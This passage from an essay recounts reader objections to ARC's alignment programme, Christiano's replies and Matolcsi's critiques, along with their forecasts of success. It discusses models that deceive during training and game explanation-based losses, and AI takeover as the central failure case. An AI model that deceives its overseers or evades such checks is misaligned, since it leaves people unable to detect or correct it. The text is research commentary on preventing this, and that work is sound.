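Several readers of *Returning to ARC* questioned the 20–30% figure. One argued that developers have not aligned current models, so it makes no sense to ask whether present methods will keep working. Christiano replied with his definition of breaking down, saying that existing models can't yet take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. The reader answered that most alignment work is building more training tasks loosely connected with good behaviour, and saw no technique in use that had much chance of scaling. Christiano thought such adjustments were more likely to help than the reader did, but did not argue the point further.

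In the same exchange, he volunteered an argument against his own project. He thinks it fairly likely that AI will take over because developers apply existing methods badly, even though those methods could have worked in principle. In that case, people might do more good by working on applying those methods well than by working on ARC's research.

The deepest objection came from a reader who doubted that anyone could find alignment in a model's computation at all. On this view, following an instruction literally may be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on what the person wanted, what they had misunderstood and who else was affected. Judging whether an employee acted as a manager intended requires knowing all of this, and the manager may never have had a definite intention. A complete account of the model's internal workings would show which computation took place but not which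 of its features matter morally, because there are endless accurate ways to summarise a computation. The reader accepted that researchers could use explanations to check narrower properties, such as whether a system had accessed data it shouldn't have, but thought that these leave out most of what people mean by alignment.

Christiano came closest to answering in his reply to the next commenter, who asked how a loss function would preserve the meaning of the property people cared about. He wrote that ARC was studying only computations, for which the meaning is exact, and would next turn to things people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. He considered it harder to refer to something behind the observations, such as an actual diamond. He had some ideas for doing this but "far from a complete story".

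This doesn't refute the objection, and the reader seems to be right about everyday questions of what a user really wanted. ARC's programme would give better answers to questions that people already know how to ask, but people would still have to choose the questions. ARC can accept that limit for its main purpose, because hardly anyone needs a full theory of human intentions to count an AI seizing control of a government as a failure. The objection is stronger in cases of subtle manipulation, where people may disagree about whether anything went wrong even when they know all the facts.

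The same commenter asked why a model that games its training wouldn't learn to game the explanations as well. Christiano replied that a loss based on behaviour gives the same score to a good model and a deceptive one that behaves identically in training, but that a loss based on mechanisms could penalise the deceptive one for how it would act elsewhere. This is an advantage if the explanation is complete. If it has gaps, training against it would favour models whose deception it misses. Matolcsi had raised the same worry about training a model to lower an unreliable estimate.

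Another reader thought ARC's plan belonged with existing research on how models generalise. Christiano partly agreed, since ARC will need learned descriptions of the world that generalise well. But he said that other researchers train for good performance on the training data and hope that some adjustment produces good behaviour elsewhere, while ARC wants to define a loss that already includes behaviour elsewhere. ARC might therefore succeed even if every competitive training method produces models that game it.

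One commenter said that the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP, the unlikely claim that a computer can quickly find any solution it can quickly check. Christiano answered that the plan might well fail, but that the two were not really related. ARC's bet is narrower, because it concerns only phenomena that some feasible search has already found, and ARC plans to observe that search. Readers also asked whether the plan would work for models that go on learning after release, or for many agents interacting over long periods. ARC currently assumes a single network with fixed weights, so both cases would need new work. Another commenter warned that a compressed account of how a model does something difficult might help people build more capable models.

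### Who is judging

Matolcsi puts the chance of the ambitious plan working at about zero, and says that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%. Christiano's 2026 estimate is at the bottom of that range, despite a year in which ARC reported unusually fast progress. The estimates may not be comparable, because his is for success by a deadline that has come closer.

None of these numbers comes from a calculation or from a record of similar forecasts. Matolcsi explains that his is so low because he reported his own view of the arguments and made no allowance for being wrong. He did this because the stakes are so high that, he writes, any probability noticeably above zero would have obliged him to go back to ARC. People at ARC have the opposite bias. Matolcsi points out that they would choose other work if they were as pessimistic as he is, so ARC's staff will always be mostly people who think the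 odds are acceptable. Christiano has thought about the programme for longer than almost anyone, and a founder who was only recruiting would hardly give it a 90% chance of failure. But he still had a stake in it, since he founded and led it and gave his estimate in a post that also advertised jobs there.

Researchers' reasons are more useful than their numerical estimates, and their concessions deserve more weight than their other claims. In its 2025 reply, ARC conceded some points about empirical regularities, although it had a strong motive not to. After writing three posts criticising the programme, Matolcsi still saw a decent chance that it would produce some useful technique, as interpretability research had produced sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting a network's activity into simpler parts). He also thought ARC deserved credit for having a plan when most interpretability researchers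 had none.

The two men also nearly agree on what would change their minds. Matolcsi wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a single method that could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for realistic models. Christiano calls explaining the AlgZoo models, which are networks of this kind, a huge milestone. The period he gave for recognising failure runs from February to August 2027, if counted from the day the post appeared.
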